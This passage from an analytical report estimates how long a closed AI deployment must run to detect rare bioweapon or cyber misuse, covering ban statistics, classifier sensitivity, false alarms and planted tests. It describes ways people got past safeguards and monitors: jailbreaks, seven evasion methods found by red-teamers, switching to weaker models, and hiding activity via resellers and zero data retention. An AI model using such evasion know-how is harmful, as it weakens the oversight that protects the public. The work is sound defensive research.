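Besides exposure, the formulas require the base rate of misuse. The largest published counts of misuse are counts of banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic gives no total number of users alongside this figure, so the rate per user-month can't be calculated from it.

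The number of banned accounts would not yield a rate of serious attempts even if total usage were known, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including the rule about which countries it serves. Even on the generous assumption that it had a billion users throughout those six months, it would have banned about one account per 530 user-months, roughly 19,000 times the rate of serious attempts on the invented service. Unless people planning mass murder are far more common than anyone believes, nearly all of these bans must be for something else.

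The count also depends on enforcement. In the preceding half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Bans therefore rose almost eightfold in six months, and the number of dangerous people is very unlikely to have grown that much. More customers, stricter enforcement, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups could each cause such an increase, and the total alone does not distinguish between them.

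Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. In the previous half-year it overturned 1,700 out of 52,000, or 3%. Appeals numbered under 4% of bans in both periods, so these figures are weak evidence about the bans that weren't appealed. Someone who opened a throwaway account for fraud has no reason to appeal, and an innocent user may not bother.

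To turn bans into a base rate, a provider would have to calculate

base rate = (bans × share that concern serious attempts) / (accounts per attempt × share of attempts that lead to a ban × exposure)

Anthropic's page gives only the first of these five quantities. The company could probably estimate the exposure and, with some work, the share of bans that involve serious attempts. The share of attempts that lead to a ban is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many attempts the company never noticed.

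Narrower counts are closer to measuring serious misuse, but they also lack a good denominator. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only the banned accounts about which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so dividing 832 by the number of users would not give the rate of malicious cyber use.

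The study is more useful as evidence of how misuse changes. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. If this increase reflects attackers' behavior and not a change in which cases had enough detail, misuse became considerably more serious within a year. The power formula assumes a steady rate, but many of its observation windows are longer than a year.

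Questions about weapons are harder still to interpret. *System Trust and Reporting* does not list them separately, and a few hundred such questions to ChatGPT could come from a few hundred curious people or from one person with serious intent. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm, but it describes its cases as the most notable the company found and says they "aren't typical misuse". The cases therefore show that such misuse occurs, but not how often.

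### Chemical and biological plots in the historical record

Historical datasets do allow a rough rate, because the world's population can serve as the denominator. The closest counterpart to a serious attempt is a plot, whether or not it led to an attack. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, records chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots as well as attacks. Its database, formerly called POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state actors), is now part of START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*.

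*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive. About 132 of them (22.3%) involved biological agents. Only 284 of the events were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those used a biological agent. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons and do not spread from person to person. START has recorded no biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin.

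The Global Terrorism Database covers a longer period but leaves out most plots that never reached an attack. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma et al., 2025) reports 353 chemical incidents in the database, which lists only a few dozen biological ones over roughly the same period.

Seth Carus, a historian of biological weapons whom Righetti cites, found only 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. START's 132 events in 35 years amount to an annual rate about 27 times as high. Much of that difference must come from how the sources define a case. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites about one bioterrorism incident a year between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats, and gives a range of 0.35 to 3.5 a year for other estimates of bioterrorism and biological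 crime.

Dividing each count by the average world population of its period gives the rates below. The last column shows how long a service with 10 million users would need to reach 95% power if its users had the same rate as the world population and the provider recognised every case.

| Source | What it counts | Number | About one per | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | Chemical attacks, 1970–2021 | 353 | 10 billion person-months | 250 years |
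| Binder | Biological plots and attacks, 1990–2024 | 132 | 20 billion person-months | 500 years |
| Binder | Biological attacks and attempts, 1990–2024 | 28 | 100 billion person-months | 2,500 years |
| Carus, cited by Righetti | Terrorists interested in biological weapons, 1900s | 14 | 260 billion person-months | 6,500 years |

These rates are almost certainly too low. START works only from public sources, and the police do not announce every plot they stop. Righetti notes that the United States has no mandatory reporting of ideologically motivated crimes that state and local authorities handle themselves. The US public record implies about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin, but some experts told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If only one biological plot in thirty becomes public, the 500 years in the table fall to about 17.

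START's own data suggest a smaller correction. The United States has under 5% of the world's people but accounts for 21% of the events. Binder finds Americans similarly overrepresented in a companion database of individual plotters and attributes this mainly to the openness of American courts. If plots are as common per person everywhere as in the United States, the worldwide count should be nearly five times as high.

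Other plots end because the planners change their minds. START knows of 32 such plots, at least 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first considered a chemical or biological attack without anyone learning of it. If they consulted a hosted model at that stage, the provider would have a chance to detect an attempt that no historical dataset contains.

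The events also come in clusters. In 1998, China attributed 22 events to a single group. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, carried out most of the attacks in the early 1990s peak, and al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, Islamic State, were behind later peaks. In the Global Terrorism Database, chemical incidents reached 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. The number of independent groups that attempted such an attack is therefore well below the number of events, and a quiet year may mean only that no such group was active.

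### Estimates of attempts per person

Nobody has made an epidemic weapon out of a virus and used it for terrorism, so Righetti had to estimate how many people would try. The central estimates of attempts per million people per year are 0.3 for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience (one attempt per 40 million person-months), 0.03 for people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject (one per 400 million), and 0.01 for others with sufficient resources (one per 1.2 billion).

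Righetti reached the central estimates by comparing several kinds of evidence. About two science graduates in 30 years pursued biological weapons in a way that suggests they might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million person-years. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents come to about 0.1 per million. Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share who act violently on them gives a lower limit, which could be as little as 0.00002. When Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters, some answers for science graduates reached 100. Righetti suspects that the people who gave the highest answers misread the question, and treats the survey as an upper limit. Even so, the choice of method can change the estimate by a factor of several million, so the central estimates depend heavily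 on judgement.

Biologists have the highest rate, but there are few of them. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 worldwide have the relevant training. If all of them used the service, the provider could expect about one attempt every 22 years and would need 67 years to reach 95% power. A service limited to vetted biologists would therefore be poorly suited to observing attempts, even though each user is more likely to make one.

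Righetti's rates apply to people able to succeed. If they held for all of the roughly 220 million people in the three groups, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year, or about one per billion person-months. That is a hundredth of the rate on the invented service.

A helpful model could raise the rate of attempts. Righetti assumes that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible, and doubles the rates for science graduates and others in a scenario where AI coaches them through laboratory work and planning. The average then rises to about one attempt per 500 million person-months. Deployment would therefore reveal a more dangerous model somewhat sooner, but hardly soon enough to help.

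### How many months each rate requires

The window for 95% power is three times the number of user-months per attempt, divided by the number of users. The table shows this window for the invented service with 10 million users, a small service with 100,000, and one with ChatGPT's 900 million.

| Serious attempts | 10 million users | 100,000 users | 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 user-months | about 1 day | 3 months | 15 minutes |
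| 1 in 1 million | 9 days | 30 months | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 months | 25 years | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 million | 30 months | 250 years | 10 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 25 years | 2,500 years | 3 months |

The shortest times are the least realistic because they count only the exposure needed for an attempt to begin, and no provider will recognise a plot 15 minutes after launch.

The first rows probably apply to common kinds of misuse, such as fraud or amateur hacking, and a medium-sized service can learn a good deal about these in a few weeks. Attempts to cause an epidemic probably belong in the last row or below it. At one attempt per billion user-months, a three-month window on the invented service has 3% power. A small laboratory with 100,000 users would have 0.03%, so it would learn almost nothing about such attempts by waiting.

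If the true rate were ten times Righetti's average, the hypothetical service would need two and a half years instead of 25. A developer who defined serious attempts more broadly, to include chemical weapons, explosives and attacks on power or water systems, would find more of them and could use a shorter window, but the evidence would be about this broader category. A provider that had seen no attempts of any kind could apply the bound to biological attempts as well, since they are part of the total. However, a provider that had seen a dozen attempted attacks on power grids would still know very little about how often people try to make pathogens.

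At ChatGPT's size, collecting even the exposure in the last row would take only about three months. The largest providers could therefore run a meaningful test for very rare attempts, if they recognised the attempts and if their users were representative of the people who would use the open weights. Other providers are likely to have too little exposure for the test to work, even if they met both conditions.

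### Why counting catastrophes would take centuries

Ignoring attempts and waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs would probably take many years, judging by the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

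Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached it. That makes 1.5% the more relevant forecast, though the participants might have revised it if they had known how soon the condition would be met.

At 1.5% a year, it would take 200 years to reach a 95% chance of at least one such epidemic, and at 0.3% it would take 1,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely and then saw a year without an epidemic should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 49.7%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 245 years without an epidemic.

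Righetti's estimates lead to similar waits for a narrower danger, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people and starts with an attack by one person or a very small group. They put the yearly risk at 0.15% now and about 1% if AI reaches the coaching scenario, so reaching 95% power would take 2,000 years at the current risk and 300 years at the higher one.

Safeguards may be worth adopting even if their effect would take centuries to observe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of the larger epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. Under the package, developers would keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and guard against users who talk a model out of its refusals, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen their customers and orders.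 The reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average, since each epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. Yet if the two rates started out equally likely, it would take about 350 years without an epidemic for the odds to reach 19 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

Having more customers does not shorten these waits, because the epidemic forecasts are for the whole world. Each calendar year adds only one year of exposure, however many people use the model.

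## How much misuse monitoring recognises

The windows calculated so far assume that the provider detects every serious attempt at misuse. A real provider will miss some. Its detection sensitivity is the share of serious attempts that anyone ever recognises as misuse. Developers publish accuracy figures for their safety filters, but these describe single messages or conversations, while an attempt may take months and look harmless for most of that time.

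### From a conversation to a recognised attempt

In the first stage of monitoring, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks users' messages and the model's answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety document for a web-browsing model released in July 2025, describes two classifiers in sequence. A fast one picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same sequence, with additional classifiers that use patterns in the model's internal activity.

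The second stage reviews the whole account, because one message rarely reveals a plan. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which seemed mundane on its own. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person.

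If the account still looks suspicious, investigators try to establish who is behind it and what else they are doing. The last stage is outside confirmation, for instance when police search a laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company may notify the police in egregious cases.

A provider can block a request without knowing whether a serious attempt at misuse lay behind it. It finds out only if somebody follows up.

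A long plot gives the provider many chances to notice it. OpenAI expects that anyone using its models to cause severe biological harm would need weeks or months of persistent questions. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, for the security organisation NTI, infers that this makes detection feasible, but also calls the speed and effectiveness of detection perhaps the most critical open question. If each of ten dangerous messages had an independent 20% chance of escaping notice, all ten would escape about once in ten million attempts. But the chances may not be independent. A person who finds one way past a classifier will probably use it again, so the tenth message may be no more likely to raise an alarm than the second.

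### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has published two papers on classifiers that guard its model Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how many more conversations the model refused with the first version in place. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a later version alongside the live service, without affecting users, and counted what it flagged. OpenAI's figures come from test sets, and SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with BioTIER, its own collection of requests.

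| Source | What it measured | Result | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Additional refusals | 0.38% of conversations | 5,000 random conversations with Claude |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Flags | 0.05% of traffic | Live traffic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Finding biology content | Found 96.0%; 73.7% of flags correct | Sample resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels |
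| OpenAI, 2025 | Finding dangerous biology content | Found 83.8%; 64.7% of flags correct | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biologists |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Refusing harmful biology requests | Refused 82.9%; allowed 95.3% of benign ones | SecureBio's BioTIER |

Anthropic's two rates measure how often the classifiers intervene in ordinary use. Nobody knows how many dangerous conversations there were, so the rates do not show how many the classifiers missed. The first rate is also based on only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

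Anthropic paid people to attack the system, and in over 1,700 hours nobody found one method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An earlier version had also withstood this test in a bounty programme, but expert attackers outside the programme then defeated it with substantial effort and automated tools. These results are good evidence that getting past the classifiers is hard, but they don't show what share of the people who try would be noticed.

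OpenAI's 83.8% is the closest of these figures to a sensitivity. The test set included borderline questions and successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor might do better on clumsier requests. But somebody had to recognise each example as dangerous before it could enter the test set. The data for GPT-6 Astra's monitor came from suspicious real conversations, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. Attempts that nobody has recognised or imagined are missing from any such set. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that sophisticated users may well succeed more often than the test results suggest.

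The share of flags that are correct is even harder to generalise to real use because it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If half of OpenAI's hard cases were dangerous, its two figures would imply that the monitor flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Ordinary conversations are much easier to recognise as harmless, but almost none of them are dangerous, so the share of flags that are correct in real use could still be close to zero.

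Providers also choose how sensitive to make a classifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refuses more of both. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote the rules behind a biology classifier in August 2026 and retrained it to allow more benign work. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful content, but a change like this during a closed deployment window may alter the classifier's sensitivity, and the provider would then have to measure it again.

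### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Suppose the invented service runs for six months, which gives 60 million user-months and an average of six serious attempts. Monitoring flags 30% of the attempts and 0.1% of the harmless user-months. The expected number of flags is then

60,000,000 × 0.001 = 60,000 false alarms

6 × 0.30 = 1.8 real attempts

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, only about one flag in 33,000 is correct, because innocent users outnumber misusers by ten million to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.000003%, with no loss of sensitivity.

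A large company could check 60,000 flags. At ten minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full-time for the six months. It would be harder for these reviewers to pick out one or two real attempts after seeing tens of thousands of false alarms. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms, 600 innocent people still go on to a full investigation. If reviewers and investigators each miss a tenth of the real attempts that reach them, overall sensitivity falls from 30% to 24%.

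A false-positive rate of 0.1% per user-month is also harder to achieve than the published per-exchange rates suggest, because one person may have many exchanges in a month. Suppose someone has 100 exchanges in a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured across all traffic. The chance of at least one false flag that month is then 4.9%, which would mean 2.9 million flagged user-months on the invented service. The real number would be lower, since false flags probably fall repeatedly on the same biologists and chemists. Even so, a provider would need to combine flags with other information about each account to get near 0.1%.

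A provider can accept more false alarms in a monitor that only prompts a review than in a filter that blocks answers. In one of the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one, and users noticed nothing unless the second also flagged the exchange. A closed deployment could use the same approach to search for attempted misuse. This would take reviewers' time and reduce the privacy of the people whose conversations they read.

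### Anthropic's five biology cases

Real attempts at misuse are hard to identify even after a long investigation. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The company wrote that, to its knowledge, it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

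The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such work can help vaccine developers, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution.

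It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent it through a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same chikungunya research. These documents now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

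In the second case, also from May 2026, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such experiments could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher hid their location, used an anonymous email address and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer. Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and study design. It does not say what first drew its attention to the account.

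In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5, a more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure also used by a banned network of accounts. The classifiers allowed the grant work because it explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

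The last two cases involved poisons that do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. A researcher might do that to hide a weapons project or to protect unpublished work. Both projects went largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says this was by design. Its classifier is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons capable of catastrophe, while these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries, so a tally of bans by reason would count them as geographic violations.

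None of the five projects is a confirmed serious attempt. A provider with the same evidence could report five attempts, because all five had dangerous uses and the people involved concealed something, or it could report none, because nobody has shown that anyone meant to cause mass harm. The power and zero-event formulas give very different results for those two counts. Outsiders can't easily determine which count is right, because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

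Examining the user's intentions may not be enough to detect misuse. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A monitor that read all their messages could have correctly classified them as meaning no harm.

Anthropic also searched for research by starting from users' affiliations rather than from suspicious messages. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an unstated number had notable dual-use potential, meaning that they could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The search shows that a provider can find relevant work, including work that its classifiers are designed to allow, by looking at who is using the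 model. It provides little evidence about people with no such affiliation, such as a lone attacker or a small cult.

Anthropic interprets the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, not that a biological threat is imminent. It concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. That may be sensible for a hosted service, but a provider that restricted these capabilities during a closed deployment would learn less about what unvetted users would do with them.

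### Conversations the provider cannot review

Some business customers use models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store their exchanges after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still block an answer as the model writes it, but investigators cannot later read the account's history. The chikungunya researchers' platform relied on this arrangement to hide content.

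Anthropic's misuse report lists data retention among the requirements for safe access to advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system in which business customers will hold the stored data themselves. But until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the new model with zero data retention.

OpenAI's monitor for harmful actions by GPT-6 Astra itself has a related limitation. Some requests arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones, so the monitor can check each request but cannot assemble the full sequence. An investigator looking for a human misuser would face the same obstacle. Shared reseller accounts cause the opposite problem by combining the histories of unrelated people.

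These gaps can reduce sensitivity out of proportion to the number of users they affect. Suppose 10% of the hypothetical service's users have zero data retention, but they make half of all serious attempts because people with something to hide seek it out. If monitoring recognises 30% of other users' attempts and none of theirs, overall sensitivity is 15%. The provider could leave these users out of its exposure, but its conclusion would then apply only to the remaining users. The conclusion would also not cover anyone who moved to a less guarded model after a refusal.

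### How missed attempts lengthen the window

If each attempt has the same independent chance of recognition, the Poisson formulas still work, with the average number of attempts multiplied by the sensitivity:

power = 1 − exp(−rate × sensitivity × exposure)

At a sensitivity of 30%, the invented service recognises an average of 0.3 attempts a month instead of one, so it needs ten months instead of three to reach 95% power. The power of a 23-day window falls from 53% to 20%.

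Sensitivity also changes the zero-event bound. After a period with no detected events, the upper bound on the product of the base rate and the sensitivity is about 3 divided by the exposure. Dividing that bound by the sensitivity gives the upper bound on the rate of attempts.

| Sensitivity | Window for 95% power | Power of a six-month window | Zero-event bound after six silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
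| 100% | 3 months | 99.8% | 1 attempt every 2 months |
| 80% | under 4 months | 99% | 1 every 7 weeks |
| 30% | 10 months | 83% | 1.7 a month |
| 10% | 30 months | 45% | 5 a month |
| 1% | 25 years | 6% | 50 a month |

With 1% sensitivity, the provider could see nothing for six months while up to 50 attempts a month took place.

Observing for longer cannot separate the rate of attempts from the sensitivity of monitoring. Suppose one service has an attempt every month and recognises 10% of them, while another has an attempt every ten months and recognises all of them. Both recognise one attempt every ten months on average, so a period of any length with no recognised attempts is equally likely on either, giving a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Recognised attempts alone cannot distinguish the services, even though the first has ten times as many attempts.

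A provider that has only a rough idea of its sensitivity needs a longer window than its best guess implies. Suppose the true sensitivity is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, which averages 30%. If attempts occur monthly, the probability of ten months without a recognised attempt is exp(−5), or 0.7%, at 50% sensitivity and exp(−1), or 37%, at 10%. The average is 19%, so the power is 81%, compared with 95% if the sensitivity were known to be 30%. A lack of recognised attempts can indicate poor monitoring as much as few attempts. After ten months without one, someone who is sure that attempts occur monthly should assign a 98% probability to the lower sensitivity.

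### Planting test cases

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to have testers imitate serious attempts and count how many the monitoring process recognises. If it recognises 30 of 100, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%. For the invented service, the window is then between seven and a half and fourteen months. If it recognised 6 of only 20, the estimate would still be 30%, but the interval would be 15% to 52% and the window about six to twenty months.

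These ranges cover only chance variation among the tests. A larger problem is that the testers may not behave like real misusers. To be realistic, the testers would need accounts with ordinary histories, weeks or months of gradual use, and some freedom to hide what they were doing. Some should use resellers or services with zero data retention, in the proportions the provider expects among real attempts. The reviewers must not know which accounts are tests, or they will look harder. Test projects can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, but the monitor must treat the stand-ins as it would treat real dangerous material.

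OpenAI ran a limited test of this kind before it released ChatGPT Agent. It sent two days of traffic from its red team, people it had asked to attack the safeguards, through its enforcement process. Every red-team member active in those two days reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the later stages can work when they receive obvious attacks. OpenAI does not say how many accounts there were, whether reviewers knew about the test, or whether they had to find the accounts among ordinary users. People trying to extract as much dangerous material as possible in a short time are also much easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

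Tests may also underestimate sensitivity, because some testers know more about the safeguards than a misuser would. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute access to its monitors' reasoning and written policies, and the institute found seven methods of evasion that each worked across many requests. OpenAI then patched all seven. Professional attackers with that much help might evade monitoring that would catch most real misusers. A provider could report separate sensitivities for novices, experts and well-informed attackers, and calculate the window for the group it worries about most.

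Planted tests are expensive, since 100 realistic attempts of a month each would take 100 months of testers' time. Without them, however, a developer has to guess the share of misuse that monitoring recognises, and that share can change the necessary window from three months to thirty. A developer prepared to delay a release by several months to gather evidence could reasonably pay for the tests.

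### Comparing two independent sources

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of cases. If the first source finds A cases, the second finds B, and C cases appear on both lists, then

estimated total = A × B / C

The share of the second list that also appears on the first, C / B, estimates the first source's sensitivity. Suppose classifiers identify 30 attempts, police tips identify 20, and six appear on both lists. The classifiers found six of the 20 that police knew about, so their sensitivity is about 30%. If their 30 attempts are about 30% of all attempts, the estimated total is 100. Together the two sources found 44, which leaves an estimated 56 that neither recognised.

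The method assumes that the sources work independently and that every attempt has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Neither assumption is likely to hold here. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya platform started with a classifier's block, so a list of investigated cases and a list of blocked cases would overlap for that reason alone. Careless people are also easy for both classifiers and police to find, while careful ones may avoid both. If these effects doubled the overlap in the example from six cases to 12, the estimated total would fall to 50 and the classifiers' apparent sensitivity would rise to 60%, twice the true figure.

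Dependence between the two lists can also reduce their overlap. The bird-flu researcher worked on weaker models because the stronger ones had protective classifiers. If the provider compared blocks on its strong models with investigations on its weak ones, it would find few people on both lists and might overestimate how many it had missed.

The formula also requires both lists to contain only real attempts. Anthropic's 30-day search of state-linked activity is the kind of second source that could test a classifier, because it started from institutions rather than flagged text. The company could report how many of the roughly 35 efforts its classifiers had also flagged. But most were ordinary science that a classifier should ignore, so flagging few of them would not indicate poor monitoring. Only the dual-use projects would be informative, and even those may include no attempt to cause harm.

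Rare attempts also give too little overlap between sources for the formula to be reliable. If two independent sources each find 30% of the attempts on the invented service over six months, they share an average of 0.54 attempts, and there is a 58% chance that they share none, in which case the formula divides by zero. A provider could apply the formula to common misuse such as fraud, where the lists would be long enough, but the result might not carry over, because people who run scams every day leave more traces than someone working quietly towards a single attack.

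## Attempts that come to light months or years later

Detection sensitivity counts every attempt that anyone ever recognises, even years after it began. A provider deciding in the sixth month whether to publish the weights knows only about the attempts recognised by then. Others may still be in preparation, or may have ended in an attack that nobody yet understands. The surfacing delay is the time from when the model is first used for an attempt to when someone recognises the attempt. Because of this delay, a window can contain several attempts even if nobody has recognised any of them by the time it ends.

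### Where the months go

If monitoring does not catch an attempt early, the delay before the provider counts it can have four parts. Preparation lasts from the first use of the model to the start of the attack. The attack itself takes minutes for a shooting and perhaps weeks for a computer intrusion. Discovery lasts until someone realises the harm was deliberate and works out who caused it. Finally, someone has to link the attack to the model, for instance by finding chats on a suspect's phone. Until then, the attack can be missing from the provider's count, even if it was on the news within an hour.

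Many people who give up during preparation will never surface at all. They reduce the sensitivity, and no amount of waiting brings them back.

Common crimes usually come to light quickly. Fraud victims notice missing money, and ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, need the victim to know. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, the attackers themselves notified the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. Across all its investigations that year, the median dwell time, or time attackers spent in a network before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

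Attackers who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting secret access, averaged 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that a company that deletes its logs after the standard 90 days cannot find out how such an intrusion began.

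Dwell time excludes the preparation before a break-in and the work of linking the break-in to a model, so an AI-assisted intrusion would take longer to surface than its dwell time suggests. A window of a few months should still reveal many of the ordinary intrusions that monitoring and investigation can recognise, but it is much less suited to detecting a project that takes half a year to prepare.

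### Reaction time in a misuse safety case

Slow attempts give the provider of a hosted model time to react. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how much time in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical hosted assistant and novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

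Their estimate of yearly harm has the form

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The integral therefore gives the average chance of success per attempt. Safeguards lower that chance by making people spend part of their time evading them, and the developer estimates how much time this takes by paying testers to defeat the safeguards.

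To study the timing, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which attempts begin at uniformly random times. At a chosen time, someone finds a method that defeats all the safeguards. People already working on an attempt keep their progress and from then on advance as fast as they would with an unprotected model. They measure how the rate of successful attempts changes, averaged over many simulation runs.

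With the example parameters, the risk takes three months to exceed the level the developer considers tolerable. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the risk exceeds that level. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure is also only illustrative.

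The developer has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the risk crosses the threshold. It would probably fail if it waited for attempts to surface. In the safety case, the warning comes from testers who keep attacking the live safeguards and search the internet for methods others have found. This only works for slow harms. If a few days of access were enough to cause a disaster, one month would be too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

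They also assume that the new method does not change how often people try. A method that spreads on social media might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would then rise faster.

In the simulation, the risk from a closed deployment climbs for many months after launch before it levels off, even while the safeguards hold. Attempts begin at a constant rate, but few people have had time to finish one in the first months. One should therefore expect a quiet start whether the eventual level of harm is low or high. If the developer publishes the weights during that quiet start, people halfway through an attempt can continue with a copy that the developer cannot restrict.

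### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified the credible and imminent planning that would have led it to contact the police (O'Leary, 2026).

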